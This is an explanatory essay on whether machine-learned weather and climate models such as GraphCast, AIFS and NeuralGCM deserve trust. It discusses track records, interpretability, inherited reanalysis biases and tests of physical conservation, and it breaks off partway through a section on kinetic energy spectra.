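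- A prediction may alter what it predicts. A forecast of an epidemic can lead to a lockdown that prevents it, whereas a forecast of rain does not affect the rain. Weather is unusual in this respect, and settings full of people who react to predictions are much harder.
- A model may learn a shortcut. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. A weather model could rely on a similar coincidence, and its scores would look fine for as long as the coincidence lasted.
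- Someone may manipulate the inputs to cause an error. Years of accurate forecasts from honest observations say little about how a model would handle tampered ones.

Grote and colleagues also criticise computational reliabilism itself. Two of its four kinds of evidence, past implementations and expert knowledge, depend on settled standards for using models, which machine learning often disrupts. In criminal justice, for example, people disagree about how much weight judges should give to an algorithm's estimate of risk. The criticism has less force in meteorology, because forecasters had ways of scoring forecasts long before learned models arrived and could apply most of them unchanged.

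### Duede's objection to relying on the record alone

The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that past accuracy alone, which he calls "brute inductive" evidence, is not enough to justify it. Duede (2022) gives two reasons in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use. And in many fields, unusual events are common as a group although each is rare, so no test set contains a fair sample of them.

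He then asks whether scientists could trust these networks the way they trust instruments. Some instruments, such as a Geiger counter, work because a physical process connects them to what they measure. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on telescopes without understanding refraction, because lenses bend light the same way regardless. A network's output has no such causal link to its subject. Other instruments, including conventional simulations, follow procedures whose principles scientists can state and defend. Scientists know the arithmetic a network performs, but not what general rules, if any, that arithmetic implements.

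Duede also does not think that networks can be trusted in the way experts are. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody can examine the proof. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could evaluate those reasons. Duede concludes that justified reliance on deep learning belongs to a new category. Grote and colleagues point out that he says little about what this category involves beyond better tools for interpreting networks.

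Forecasters can establish by trial where a learned model works, as astronomers did with their telescopes, but they can generalize less from each success. A mercury thermometer that is accurate at 10 °C and 20 °C is very likely to be accurate at 15 °C, because mercury expands smoothly. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a network with hundreds of millions of weights, so forecasters need some other reason to think that the next case resembles the ones they have tested.

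Rathkopf (2026) states this requirement explicitly in *From Hallucination to Reliability*. Past success is evidence of future success only if the conditions are relevantly similar, and people need background knowledge to judge which similarities matter. A meteorologist knows, for instance, that good scores for winter storms are little evidence of how well a model will forecast summer thunderstorms. So even someone who relies on the record needs atmospheric science, at least to decide which part of the record applies.

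### How much a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a model's forecast for one town fails, by whatever standard the user sets, with probability p each day, and that the days are independent. The probability of no failures in n days is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

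because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is good except when n is very small.

| Record without a failure | n | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three storms | 3 | 63% |
| Six months of daily forecasts | 180 | about 1 in 60 |
| Ten years of daily forecasts | 3,650 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 820 years of daily forecasts | 300,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

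Even ten perfect years do not rule out a failure about every three years. A single failure in that time would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 770. The row for three storms is also realistic, since the 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, according to CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University. Perfect forecasts of all three would not rule out the model failing on more than half of such storms.

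The true limits are usually looser, because successive days are not independent. If weather patterns lasted five days each, ten years would contain only about 730 independent trials, and the limit would be about 1 in 240. Scoring forecasts at thousands of places adds trials, but far fewer than the number of places, because one storm can spoil the forecast for a whole region. Strictly speaking, an upgraded simulator also starts with no record of its own, although developers can run it on past dates that they kept out of its training.

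These limits apply equally to physics-based models. The IFS has a much longer history, but that history spans many versions of the model. Its support from physical theory counts for something, but nobody has converted that support into a failure rate. The lack of a failure rate hardly matters for everyday decisions, since a record can easily show that a model is right often enough to be useful, but it does matter when a single failure could be catastrophic.

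### Failures hidden by average scores

Most published scores are averages, and an average can hide a rare, severe error. Suppose that over ten years one model's temperature forecast is wrong by 1 °C every day except one, when it is wrong by 15 °C. Another model is wrong by 1.1 °C every day. The first model scores better, with a mean squared error of 1.06 against 1.21, even though squared error penalises large mistakes heavily. If the 15 °C error fell in a deadly heatwave, most users would have been better off with the second model.

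Someone who relies on the record can answer that this is a reason to keep better records. AIFS's hurricane results support that answer. Its track scores showed no problem, but separate scores for intensity revealed the failure within a season, without anyone having to understand the network. Forecasters can also keep separate scores for heatwaves, rapidly strengthening storms or particular regions, although extremes need specially designed scores.

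Dividing the record to check for particular failures works only if someone has thought to look for them and they have happened often enough to count. Each division also leaves fewer cases in each part. Ten years of forecasts may contain thousands of ordinary days but only a handful of dangerous heatwaves, and no storms stronger than any in the training data.

Rathkopf proposes judging the whole procedure in which people use a model, since the procedure may be more reliable than the model itself. His weather example is SEEDS, a diffusion model that takes a few forecasts from a physics-based ensemble and generates many more, typically 512. Its developers could not rule out that some of the generated forecasts were physically impossible. But each one contributes little to the estimated probabilities, so a few bad ones do little harm unless they all err in the same direction. The developers also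 tested the probabilities against past weather that they had kept out of training.

When hurricane forecasters compare DeepMind's predicted track with those from physics-based models, a large error in one model would stand out. The comparison helps less if all the models miss the same event.

Rathkopf is partly responding to the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who argues that rigorous uses of a model require knowledge of how and why it fails. Rathkopf thinks it is enough to know the conditions in which errors occur and to have independent knowledge of the system, without tracing each error to its source in the network. Forecasters can learn those conditions from the record when errors are common, but they have few or no cases of the rarest errors and would need another way to anticipate them.

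## The view that scientists must understand a model's parts

One way to anticipate rare errors is to find out which part of a model causes which behaviour. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that physics-based climate models earned trust partly because scientists could do this, and that machine-learned models should meet the same standard.

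Component-level understanding is the ability to identify a particular part of a model as the reason it fails or succeeds. In a physics-based model, the part might be a parameterisation. In a neural network, it might be a layer or a mathematical operation in the design. Component-level understanding differs from instrumental understanding, which is knowing how well a model scores on a test, and from statistical understanding, which is knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs.

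### What input–output explanations leave out

Most methods for explaining neural networks are post hoc, meaning researchers apply them from the outside to a trained network. Some methods alter the inputs and record how the output changes. Others calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. González-Abad and others, for example, applied a gradient method to networks that turn coarse climate data into detailed maps. One network's predictions of surface temperature in North America depended most on air temperature at several heights, which makes physical sense.

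O'Loughlin and colleagues think such results are useful but limited, because they do not reveal how the network gets from input to output. Suppose one network always returns the temperature it receives, while another does the same up to 40 °C but returns 40 °C for anything hotter. For any input below 40 °C, a gradient method gives the same explanation for both networks, which is that the output rises by one degree for each degree of input. To tell them apart, someone would have to know about the cap or test the networks at higher temperatures.

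Post hoc methods also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite interviews in which 84% of practitioners reported such conflicts. In a related online study, 86% of responses indicated that people either resolved the conflict arbitrarily, for instance by choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Tracing a fault to its source

One of their examples from physics-based modelling is the Community Earth System Model 2 (CESM2), an American climate model. Its climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, was too high, but standard simulations had not exposed the problem. Zhu and others then used CESM2 to simulate the coldest part of the last ice age. The simulation became unstable, which had not happened with the previous version of the model.

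CESM2 had a new microphysics scheme, the set of formulas for how cloud droplets and ice crystals form and grow. When researchers put the old scheme back, the model behaved as expected. They then found and corrected wrong values for the concentrations of cloud particles.

The parallel case in machine learning is a weather model by Pathak and others that became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its network used Fourier transforms, which describe a field as a sum of waves. On a latitude–longitude map, a Fourier transform treats opposite edges as joined, which is correct for east and west but wrongly joins the North Pole to the South Pole. The developers suspected that this caused the instability. Bonev and others replaced the Fourier transforms with spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns made for a sphere, and the new model ran stably for up to a year. An input–output explanation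 would have helped little, because the mistake was in the network's geometry.

In this case the developers understood an operation that people had chosen, but they did not need to know what any of the trained weights did. The example therefore supports the case for careful design more than the claim that anyone can explain what a network has learned.

O'Loughlin (2026), in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, adds that knowing a model's parts lets scientists test more counterfactuals, such as whether an instability would persist with another cloud scheme or another type of layer. He thinks this helps them show decision-makers when and why a model deserves trust. However, these tests only show how the model behaves. They help scientists judge its projections of the real climate when the scientists also know how a part should behave in the new conditions. For example, if a projection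 depends heavily on ice clouds, and the ice-cloud formula is known to be poor in warm climates, they have a reason to doubt that projection in particular.

### Two objections

The first objection is that the parts of a climate model interact too strongly for anyone to trace an error to one of them. Winsberg and the philosopher Johannes Lenhard call this fuzzy modularity. Suppose a cloud scheme reflects 5 watts per square metre too much sunlight, while errors elsewhere trap 5 watts too much heat, so the model's overall energy balance looks right. If someone installs a perfect cloud scheme, the model gains 5 watts too much, and a scientist relying on a simple swap test would wrongly blame the new scheme.

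*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a version of the climate model ICON-A that uses a cloud formula researchers derived from data. The new formula was an improvement, provided that they recalibrated it together with the model's existing formulas.

O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that component-level understanding comes in degrees, and O'Loughlin (2026) expects explanations to remain incomplete. The objection weakens many diagnoses without ruling them out. The CESM2 diagnosis is stronger than one based on a swap test alone because the researchers then found specific wrong values.

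A reliabilist could object instead that once a model's error rate has been measured, understanding its parts gives no further reason to trust it. In both the CESM2 and the Fourier cases, a test revealed the fault, and knowledge of the parts helped people repair it. Someone deciding whether to rely on tomorrow's forecast can check thousands of past forecasts, and knowing what each layer does tells them little more. Understanding matters more for developers, who have to fix the model, and for projections that nobody can check against observations.

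A model that is easier to explain is not necessarily more accurate. Beucler and others built conservation laws into one network that imitated convection, and only penalised another for breaking them during training. Both did better than an unconstrained network in a climate 4 °C warmer. O'Loughlin and colleagues still prefer the built-in version, because its physically consistent answers have a known physical cause. This preference is reasonable, but the comparison gives little evidence that the built-in version is more reliable.

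### NeuralGCM, a solver with a learned part

Modellers can give a learned simulator identifiable parts by keeping the equations they trust and learning the rest from data. The best-known hybrid of this kind is NeuralGCM, from Google Research, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*.

The program first converts the current state of the atmosphere into the variables that its solver uses. The solver, called the dynamical core, calculates how quickly wind, temperature and humidity are changing because of large-scale motion, gravity and the Coriolis effect. A neural network then looks at each vertical column of air separately and estimates the further changes that parameterisations would normally supply, including those from clouds, radiation and small-scale turbulence. The program adds the two contributions and moves forward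 by a short step. In simplified form:

next state = current state + Δt × (D + N)

where D is the solver's rate of change, N is the network's, and Δt is the length of the step.

Earlier hybrids mostly trained the network separately and then inserted it into a running model, where its errors could build up and make the model drift or crash. The developers of NeuralGCM wrote the solver so that a computer can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would affect the forecast hundreds of steps later. This let them train the network inside the running model, starting with 6-hour forecasts and lengthening them to up to five days.

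Kochkov and colleagues tested NeuralGCM on 732 starting times in 2020, a year they kept out of the training data. The ensemble version had lower errors than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for almost all variables and lead times. The single-forecast version was about as accurate over the first few days as GraphCast, a purely learned model from Google DeepMind. Its maps were sharper than GraphCast's but blurrier than those of ECMWF's physics-based model.

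The design also makes some quantities easier to trace. The solver handles the transport of water between columns, so any other change in a column's water must come from rain or evaporation. The first version could calculate only the difference between them. In *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026) added a network that predicts rain and trained it on satellite rainfall estimates. The program then calculates evaporation from the water budget. If a column has a net loss of 5 mm and the network predicts 6 mm of rain, evaporation must have supplied 1 mm.

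This version forecast rain better than ECMWF's ensemble on all 15 days by most of the measures Yuval and colleagues used. It did worse on other variables, as they expected from its coarse grid, with points roughly 300 km apart. In long simulations with observed sea temperatures, its average rainfall was off by 0.45 mm a day, compared with 0.74 mm for 37 conventional climate simulations.

Stability has been a persistent problem. In the 2024 study, 35 of 37 two-year runs finished, and *GCMagicc v1* (2026) reports that only 22 of 37 forty-year runs did. The rainfall version completed all 37 of its twenty-year runs, but Yuval and colleagues had to train about 50 to 100 models to get one that was reliably stable. They found several changes that helped, but they obtained a stable model partly by trying many, so their success does not show that they know which part causes the instability.

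A familiar solver lets researchers use familiar tests and repairs. The 2026 paper *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* puts NeuralGCM through idealised experiments and compares the results with observations and physics-based models. To keep the runs stable, the experiments hold global average surface pressure constant. Surface pressure reflects the weight of the air above, so this serves much the same purpose as the mass fixer in the IFS.

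Kochkov and colleagues state that the 2024 model does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced a three-year project to develop a successor, NeuralGCM+, with an ocean and more established physics. Ai2 thinks that a network limited to single columns may generalise better as the climate warms because its task is simpler, but says this has not yet been shown.

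### WSINDy, which learns equations

Equation discovery goes further than a hybrid, because what it learns is itself a readable formula. A researcher supplies a list of candidate terms, and the algorithm looks for a combination that fits the data while using as few terms as possible. For example, suppose that a room cools towards an outdoor temperature of 10 °C, closing a fifth of the gap per hour. Given the candidates 1, T and T², a successful fit would return

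dT/dt = 2 − 0.2T

with no T² term. A physicist can rewrite this as −0.2(T − 10) and recognise Newton's law of cooling.

Real measurements are noisy, which makes rates of change hard to estimate. If a thermometer can be wrong by 0.1 °C and takes a reading every minute, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.2 °C, or 12 °C per hour. That would swamp the room's actual cooling. WSINDy (Weak form Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics) avoids the problem by multiplying both sides of the equation by a smooth function φ that is zero at the start and end of a time window, and then integrating. Integration by parts gives

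∫ φ (dT/dt) dt = −∫ (dφ/dt) T dt

so the algorithm only has to differentiate φ, which it knows exactly, and never the noisy data.

Sarah Stanley describes a test of WSINDy on atmospheric data by Minor and others in Eos (2025), the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. WSINDy recovered the known equations from simulated data and governing equations from a global dataset produced by data assimilation. The second result is harder to interpret because a model used in data assimilation already contains equations of motion, and WSINDy may have recovered some of those. The researchers say the method needs refinement before it can accurately identify realistic equations for the wind. So far it has mostly confirmed equations that physicists already had, and it does not replace a full forecasting model.

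### Looking for parts inside a trained network

Researchers have also begun to look for meaningful parts in networks that nobody designed to have them. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied GraphCast, which represents each location on its internal mesh by 512 numbers. Individual numbers meant little, so MacMillan and Ouellette trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 512 numbers as a combination of at most 32 patterns, or features, from a learned list of 4,096.

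Some features corresponded to recognisable weather. One was active around tropical cyclones, with an F1 score of 0.48. This score combines the share of the storms that a feature covers with the share of its activity that falls inside them, and a perfect match scores 1. No single number in the original network scored above 0.01. Other features followed the extent of sea ice, although GraphCast receives no sea-ice data.

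A feature that coincides with cyclones might still have no effect on the forecast. To check, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the strength of the cyclone feature at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The storm grew stronger or weaker along with the feature and kept roughly the same path. The largest increase, 50%, produced a runaway storm that was physically impossible. These results are much better evidence than a correlation that the feature affects the forecast. But MacMillan and Ouellette caution that later layers may partly correct an artificial change, so a realistic-looking storm does not prove that the feature contains a full representation of a cyclone.

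The features also depend on how researchers look for them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point. The best cyclone feature scored from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five. Each time, several features shared the information about a storm's position, strength and pressure pattern, but the particular features differed. A cloud scheme, by contrast, is the same code whoever examines it. The general arrangement may be better to study than any single feature, because it recurred in all five autoencoders.

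*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied such methods extensively to weather models. One finding, however, resembles the Fourier case. MacMillan and Ouellette found features that follow the layout of GraphCast's mesh and often have nothing to do with the weather. Nobody knows yet whether these features harm the forecasts. If they do, developers would have a specific flaw to fix.

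### Whether hybrids forecast better

A working group of the World Meteorological Organization started the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP) in late 2024 to compare all three kinds of model under the same rules. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) report the first results in *WP-MIP*. Eleven institutions have contributed ten-day forecasts from 122 starting dates in 2024. In one set of forecasts, each centre starts from its own analysis. In the other, every centre starts from ECMWF's analysis, so that differences in the results come from the models rather than from their starting conditions.

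The three hybrids in WP-MIP work differently from NeuralGCM. Each is a complete physics-based model that a learned forecast steers, a technique called spectral nudging. At scales larger than about 2,000 km, the program adds a correction at every step:

correction per hour = (learned forecast − current state) / τ

where τ is 6 or 12 hours. With τ at 12 hours, a gap of 3 °C adds a pull of 0.25 °C per hour. The physics-based model produces the smaller features itself.

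At a height of about 5.5 km, the Canadian and UK hybrids had about the same temperature errors as ECMWF's physics-based model, and much smaller errors than their own centres' physics-based models. Their errors were 0.1 to 0.2 °C larger than those of the learned forecasts that steered them. However, by day ten the hybrids had kept most of their small-scale wind variation, while all the purely learned models had lost much of theirs. This smoothing lowers the average error, which partly explains the learned models' better scores. All six learned models in the comparison were trained to minimise squared error. The comparison did not include the newer learned ensembles, which avoid much of this smoothing.

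Hybrid models are not generally more accurate than purely learned ones at forecasting weather. NeuralGCM's strongest result is for rain, but Yuval and colleagues say their comparison with GenCast, a purely learned model, cannot show which approach is better because the two models were trained on different rainfall data. *WeatherNext 3*, a learned model from Google DeepMind, has since set a new state of the art for medium-range forecasts.

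Results from climate simulations are similar. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of NeuralGCM with six purely learned models. NeuralGCM was among the best at reproducing recent warming. When the researchers made the sea surface 4 °C warmer, NeuralGCM and one of the purely learned models responded plausibly, but several others did not. Henn and colleagues think some of the differences may come from how each model fills in missing sea temperatures over land, but that other factors, such as network design, must also contribute.

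Hybrids are easier to explain, but only in part. With NeuralGCM, scientists can separate the effects of large-scale motion from those of the learned part. But a single network represents clouds, radiation and turbulence together, so they cannot trace an error to the cloud scheme as they did with CESM2. The WP-MIP hybrids keep all their conventional parameterisations, but they can take on errors from the forecasts that steer them. The Canadian hybrid gradually becomes too cold, as does the machine-learned model that steers it. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues traced the hybrid's drift to that model but are less sure why the model drifts. They suspect a mismatch between ERA5 and the analyses used in the last stage of training. Several of the physics-based models also have temperature errors that their developers are still trying to explain.

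## How much physics the learned models inherit from their data

A purely learned model such as AIFS or GraphCast contains no equations of motion, but nearly all its training data came from a system that does. People who disagree about what makes these models trustworthy therefore also disagree about how much of their skill comes from the physics in that system.

### Physics in the training data and the starting state

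Observations determine only part of what ERA5 contains. In *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations*, McNally, Lessig and colleagues (2024) explain that most weather observations come from satellite sensors, which measure radiation from thick layers of air. Many different vertical temperature profiles would produce the same measurement. A short forecast helps data assimilation select among them, so much of the fine vertical detail in an analysis comes from the physics-based model.

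The model also links variables to one another. Outside the tropics, the Coriolis effect nearly cancels the pressure-gradient force in large-scale flow, so the wind blows almost parallel to lines of equal pressure. When a pressure reading changes the analysis, the assimilation system adjusts the nearby wind to match. A network trained on ERA5 therefore gets millions of examples in which this balance approximately holds.

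Physics enters again each time the learned model runs. *GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) reports that ECMWF's assimilation system takes in more than 20 million observations every 12 hours, and that its analyses are the starting states for both the IFS and AIFS. Without the physics-based model, AIFS in its present form would have no new ECMWF analysis to start from. *WeatherNext 3* also takes in hourly satellite images, but it still needs an analysis. Analyses come only every six hours, so for the hours in between it starts from a short forecast by ECMWF's physics-based model.

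### Borrowed credibility or an independent record

On one reading, a network that reproduces the IFS's analyses well deserves some of the trust that the IFS has earned through tests of its physics, because the analyses contain some of that physics. *FuXiWeather2* (2026), which presents a learned forecasting system, calls the usual learned models "reanalysis emulators". McNally and colleagues write that many learned systems have an "implicit, unknown and unquantified dependence" on the physics-based models they compete with.

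If AIFS inherits physics from its training data, someone can accept its ten-day forecasts and still hold that credibility comes from known laws. But credibility gained this way is limited, because no equation makes the network keep wind and pressure in balance in atmospheric states unlike those in its training data.

A reliabilist would answer that the origin of the training data is irrelevant once forecasters have scored the model against independent observations, because the score already reflects whatever the model gained or lost by learning from ERA5. For example, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that GenCast and FGN forecast extreme heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and station observations confirmed the result. Someone planning for a heatwave can use that finding without knowing where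 the models' skill came from.

The result also seems to conflict with the first reading, because a copy should not outperform the original. The explanation is that observations keep correcting ERA5. Suppose the physics-based model warms the air over some region by 0.1 °C too much every six hours, and observations then remove half of any error. The errors settle into a cycle in which each analysis is 0.1 °C too warm, the six-hour forecast from it is 0.2 °C too warm, and observations reduce the error to 0.1 °C in the next analysis.

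A five-day forecast by the physics-based model gets no such corrections, so after 20 steps it is 2.1 °C too warm. A network trained on the analyses learns the change from each one to the next. That change is correct because both analyses contain the same error, so the network's five-day forecast is still only 0.1 °C too warm. Real errors are less regular, but the example shows that a learned model can avoid the physics-based model's drift and still inherit a constant bias. What the network learns comes only partly from the physics-based model, since observations supplied the correction. Where there were no observations, the network would learn the physics-based model's errors in full.

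### Forecasting directly from observations

Models trained without reanalysis make it possible to tell how much reanalysis matters, and researchers at ECMWF have built some. The prototype by McNally and colleagues takes satellite measurements from one 12-hour period and predicts the satellite measurements and weather-station reports for the next. In one case, it predicted a hook-shaped cloud over the North Pacific that had not yet formed in the input. In another, it produced realistic winds in a European storm, although its input contained no wind measurements. These were individual cases, and McNally and colleagues called the results preliminary.

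GraphDOP, the next model in this line, was trained on observations from 2004 to 2021, including data from satellites, weather stations, ships, buoys and balloons. Alexe and colleagues did not use ERA5 fields as inputs or targets, but they did use ERA5 to screen out gross errors in some of the observations. They also left out winds that meteorologists estimate by tracking clouds in satellite images, because working out the height of such a wind usually requires a physics-based model. A later version includes these winds. Ben-Bouallègue argues more generally that data-driven models are not free of theory, because assumptions enter through how data are collected and processed and how the network is designed.

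In *Learning from nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) tested how much GraphDOP could infer from limited data by training a version only on infrared measurements from satellites that view one side of the Earth. These measurements are not directly sensitive to surface pressure, yet the model placed a storm south of Iceland quite accurately and got its depth about right. It also captured the jet stream, though Lean and colleagues do not know how. It might follow features from one image to the next, or recognise cloud patterns that usually accompany certain winds. On the other side of the Earth, its errors were about as large as those from using the average weather for the season.

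A related ECMWF model, AIFS-DOP, reconstructed the weather of 1981 to 2022 from observations, without training on ERA5 or any other reanalysis. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that the model had learned the relationship between wind and the pressure field, including the role of the Coriolis effect. Measured against independent observations, its upper-level wind errors were close to ERA5's at the same resolution. It was too humid in dry regions such as the poles, and it made hurricanes too weak, as expected with a grid spacing of about 112 km.

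These experiments count against a strong version of the first reading, that a network can get its physics only from a physics-based model. A network can learn at least some of the atmosphere's structure from measurements. The scores are mixed on whether it can learn enough to match the best forecasts.

In the 2024 tests, GraphDOP's one-day forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground had errors 15% smaller than the IFS's. The comparison somewhat favoured GraphDOP, which used observations up to about five hours more recent. Alexe and colleagues also noted that routine statistical correction can reduce the IFS's errors at stations by 10 to 15%. They concluded that GraphDOP's medium-range forecasts overall were not yet close to those of the best physics-based systems.

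GraphDOP has since improved. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts from a newer version, and from the IFS at the same resolution, with observations from June 2022. For temperature near the ground, GraphDOP's error began at 1.8 °C and the IFS's at 2.4 °C, and the two converged by day four. Higher up, outside the tropics, the two models were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was better. Both models' errors were larger in winter.

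The IFS's remaining lead over GraphDOP may not be due only to its physical equations. GraphDOP starts from 12 hours of observations and carries nothing over from earlier ones, whereas each ECMWF analysis builds on the previous forecast. Lean and colleagues plan to give GraphDOP a similar memory, which may close some of the gap.

Aardvark Weather runs without physics-based models, but its training depends on them. In *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024) first trained one network to turn observations into ERA5 states and another to predict the next day's ERA5 state from the current one. They then adjusted the second network to work with the first one's output. Once trained, Aardvark needs only observations, about 8% of those available to conventional systems. It beat the US Global Forecast System at all lead times for near-surface temperature and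 sea-level pressure. At a height of about 5.5 km, its forecasts of the pressure pattern were worse than those of both the US and ECMWF models for the first eight days. Vaughan and colleagues scored these global forecasts against ERA5, so even ECMWF's own starting state had some measured error.

Training a model with and without reanalysis shows more directly what reanalysis adds. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) does this for satellite images of clouds. Adding ERA5's winds, temperature and humidity to the input improved the forecasts at every lead time. With them, the learned model beat a physics-based model at lead times up to about six hours and fell behind at longer ones. The improvement shows that ERA5 contains useful information missing from the images, but some of that information may come from the other observations in ERA5 rather than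 from its physics.

FuXiWeather2's developers deliberately trained it to match both reanalysis and raw observations, relying on the reanalysis to keep forecasts physically consistent and on the observations to correct errors in the reanalysis. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast, a regional model trained only on observations that is competitive with operational physics-based forecasts. It also notes that systems replacing the whole process from observations to forecast still trail operational ones significantly. For now, reanalysis seems to be very useful training data, but not indispensable.

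### Errors inherited from reanalysis

*The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023), an early comparison of a learned model with the IFS, observed that learned models appear to inherit drawbacks as well as advantages from the system that produced their training data. Scoring against the same data can hide the drawbacks. If ERA5 is always 2 °C too warm in some valley, a network that reproduces the error gets a perfect score there, while one that forecasts the true temperature is scored as 2 °C too cold.

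Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, looked for errors inherited from training data in seven learned models' forecasts for India. The models' errors in surface temperature and wind were 15 to 45% larger when measured against 458 weather stations than against ERA5. Six of the seven generally scored best against ERA5, their main training source. Aurora, which was trained on a mixture of datasets, scored best against ECMWF's operational forecasts. Not all of the difference between the station and ERA5 results is inherited error, because a weather station measures one spot and a model predicts the average over a grid cell. Even a perfect forecast of that average would often differ from the station's reading.

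Rainfall is a clearer example. Gupta and colleagues point out that ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from India, so its rainfall there depends heavily on the IFS's formulas for clouds and convection. The forecasts by GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast had nearly the same mix of light and heavy rain as ERA5, but compared with rain gauges in the 2024 monsoon, they had too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. Checking them only against ERA5 would have revealed little wrong. Gauges tend to catch less rain than falls, which would make the true shortfall in heavy rain larger.

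Learned models inherit constant errors in their training data more fully than occasional ones, which mostly average out in training. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes occasional faults in ERA5's morning temperatures over Ethiopia, which were found because GraphCast's forecasts differed from them. These faults might be expected to give GraphCast a slight warm bias there. If ERA5 were 5 °C too warm on one day in 50, and nothing in the inputs indicated which day, training on squared error would favour adding 0.1 °C every day. GraphCast did have a slight warm bias in the region, larger than in about 99% of regions of that size, but cold biases of the same magnitude were not unusual elsewhere. Constant errors are also harder to notice by comparing a model with its data.

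Developers can reduce inherited errors by also training models on observations. WeatherNext 3 makes one set of temperature forecasts learned from analyses and another learned from weather stations. At airport stations kept out of training, the station-based forecasts were substantially more accurate. But they had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The developers greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour at random locations, with values from ERA5 or from ECMWF's operational analyses and short forecasts.

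The reliabilist's answer is therefore strongest where observations are plentiful. At an airport with a good thermometer, we can measure how accurate the forecasts have been, whatever the model learned from. In a remote Himalayan valley, the learned model's forecast depends much more on the physics-based model, and there may be no thermometer to check either one against.

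## Whether machine-learned forecasts obey physical laws

Researchers can calculate physical quantities from the forecasts of a network trained on ERA5 to test whether it keeps wind and pressure in balance. They mostly check whether totals such as mass stay constant, how much energy the wind has at each scale, whether forces balance, and how fast tiny errors grow.

*PhysMetrics.Weather*, by Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), is the widest comparison. It compares ten-day forecasts started on each day of 2020 by the IFS, the hybrid NeuralGCM and three purely learned models: GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. It includes only deterministic forecasts, so it leaves out the newer learned ensembles.

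### Conservation of mass and energy

Over ten days, the atmosphere gains and loses almost no dry air. Dividing the surface pressure, p, by the acceleration of gravity, g, gives the mass of the air above each square metre. Subtracting the mass of water vapour, W, leaves the dry air. The global total is

M = sum over all grid cells of area × (p/g − W)

Kasteleyn and colleagues fit a straight line to M over the course of a forecast and report its slope as a percentage of the starting mass per day. This slope should be zero. Water vapour and energy change in reality, as water evaporates and sunlight arrives, so for these they subtract the trend in ERA5 over the same days.

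| Drift over ten days (% per day) | IFS | NeuralGCM | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | +0.0003 | −0.0001 | −0.0031 | +0.0023 |
| Water vapour, relative to ERA5 | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.18 | −0.27 |
| Total energy, relative to ERA5 | −0.010 | +0.003 | −0.002 | −0.018 |

GraphCast loses 0.03% of its dry air in ten days, or about 0.3 hPa of surface pressure, which is too little for a forecaster to notice. The errors in water vapour are larger. Relative to ERA5, Pangu-Weather loses 2.7% of its vapour in ten days and GraphCast gains 1.8%. The IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, loses about 1%, and its energy drifts further than GraphCast's, so the results don't cleanly separate physics-based from learned models. Kasteleyn and colleagues point out that ECMWF optimises the IFS for accuracy over days rather than for conserving mass and energy over years.

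The archive of forecasts has no surface pressure for NeuralGCM, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's instead. Surface pressure determines nearly all of the dry-air mass, so NeuralGCM's figure for dry air, the best of the models compared, mostly describes ERA5. Its figures for water and energy are more informative, because they use surface pressure only to set the bottom of each column of air.

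### Energy at each scale

Any map of the wind can be written as a sum of waves of different lengths. The wavenumber k is roughly the number of wavelengths that fit around the Earth, so waves with k = 100 are about 400 km long. The kinetic energy at wavenumber k is

E(k) = ½ × sum over m of ( |u(k,m)|² + |v(k,m)|² )

where u(k,m) and v(k,m) are the strengths of the waves in the east–west and north–south wind, and m runs over the different wave patterns with that wavenumber. A plot of E against k is the kinetic energy spectrum. Blurred forecasts have too little energy at high k.

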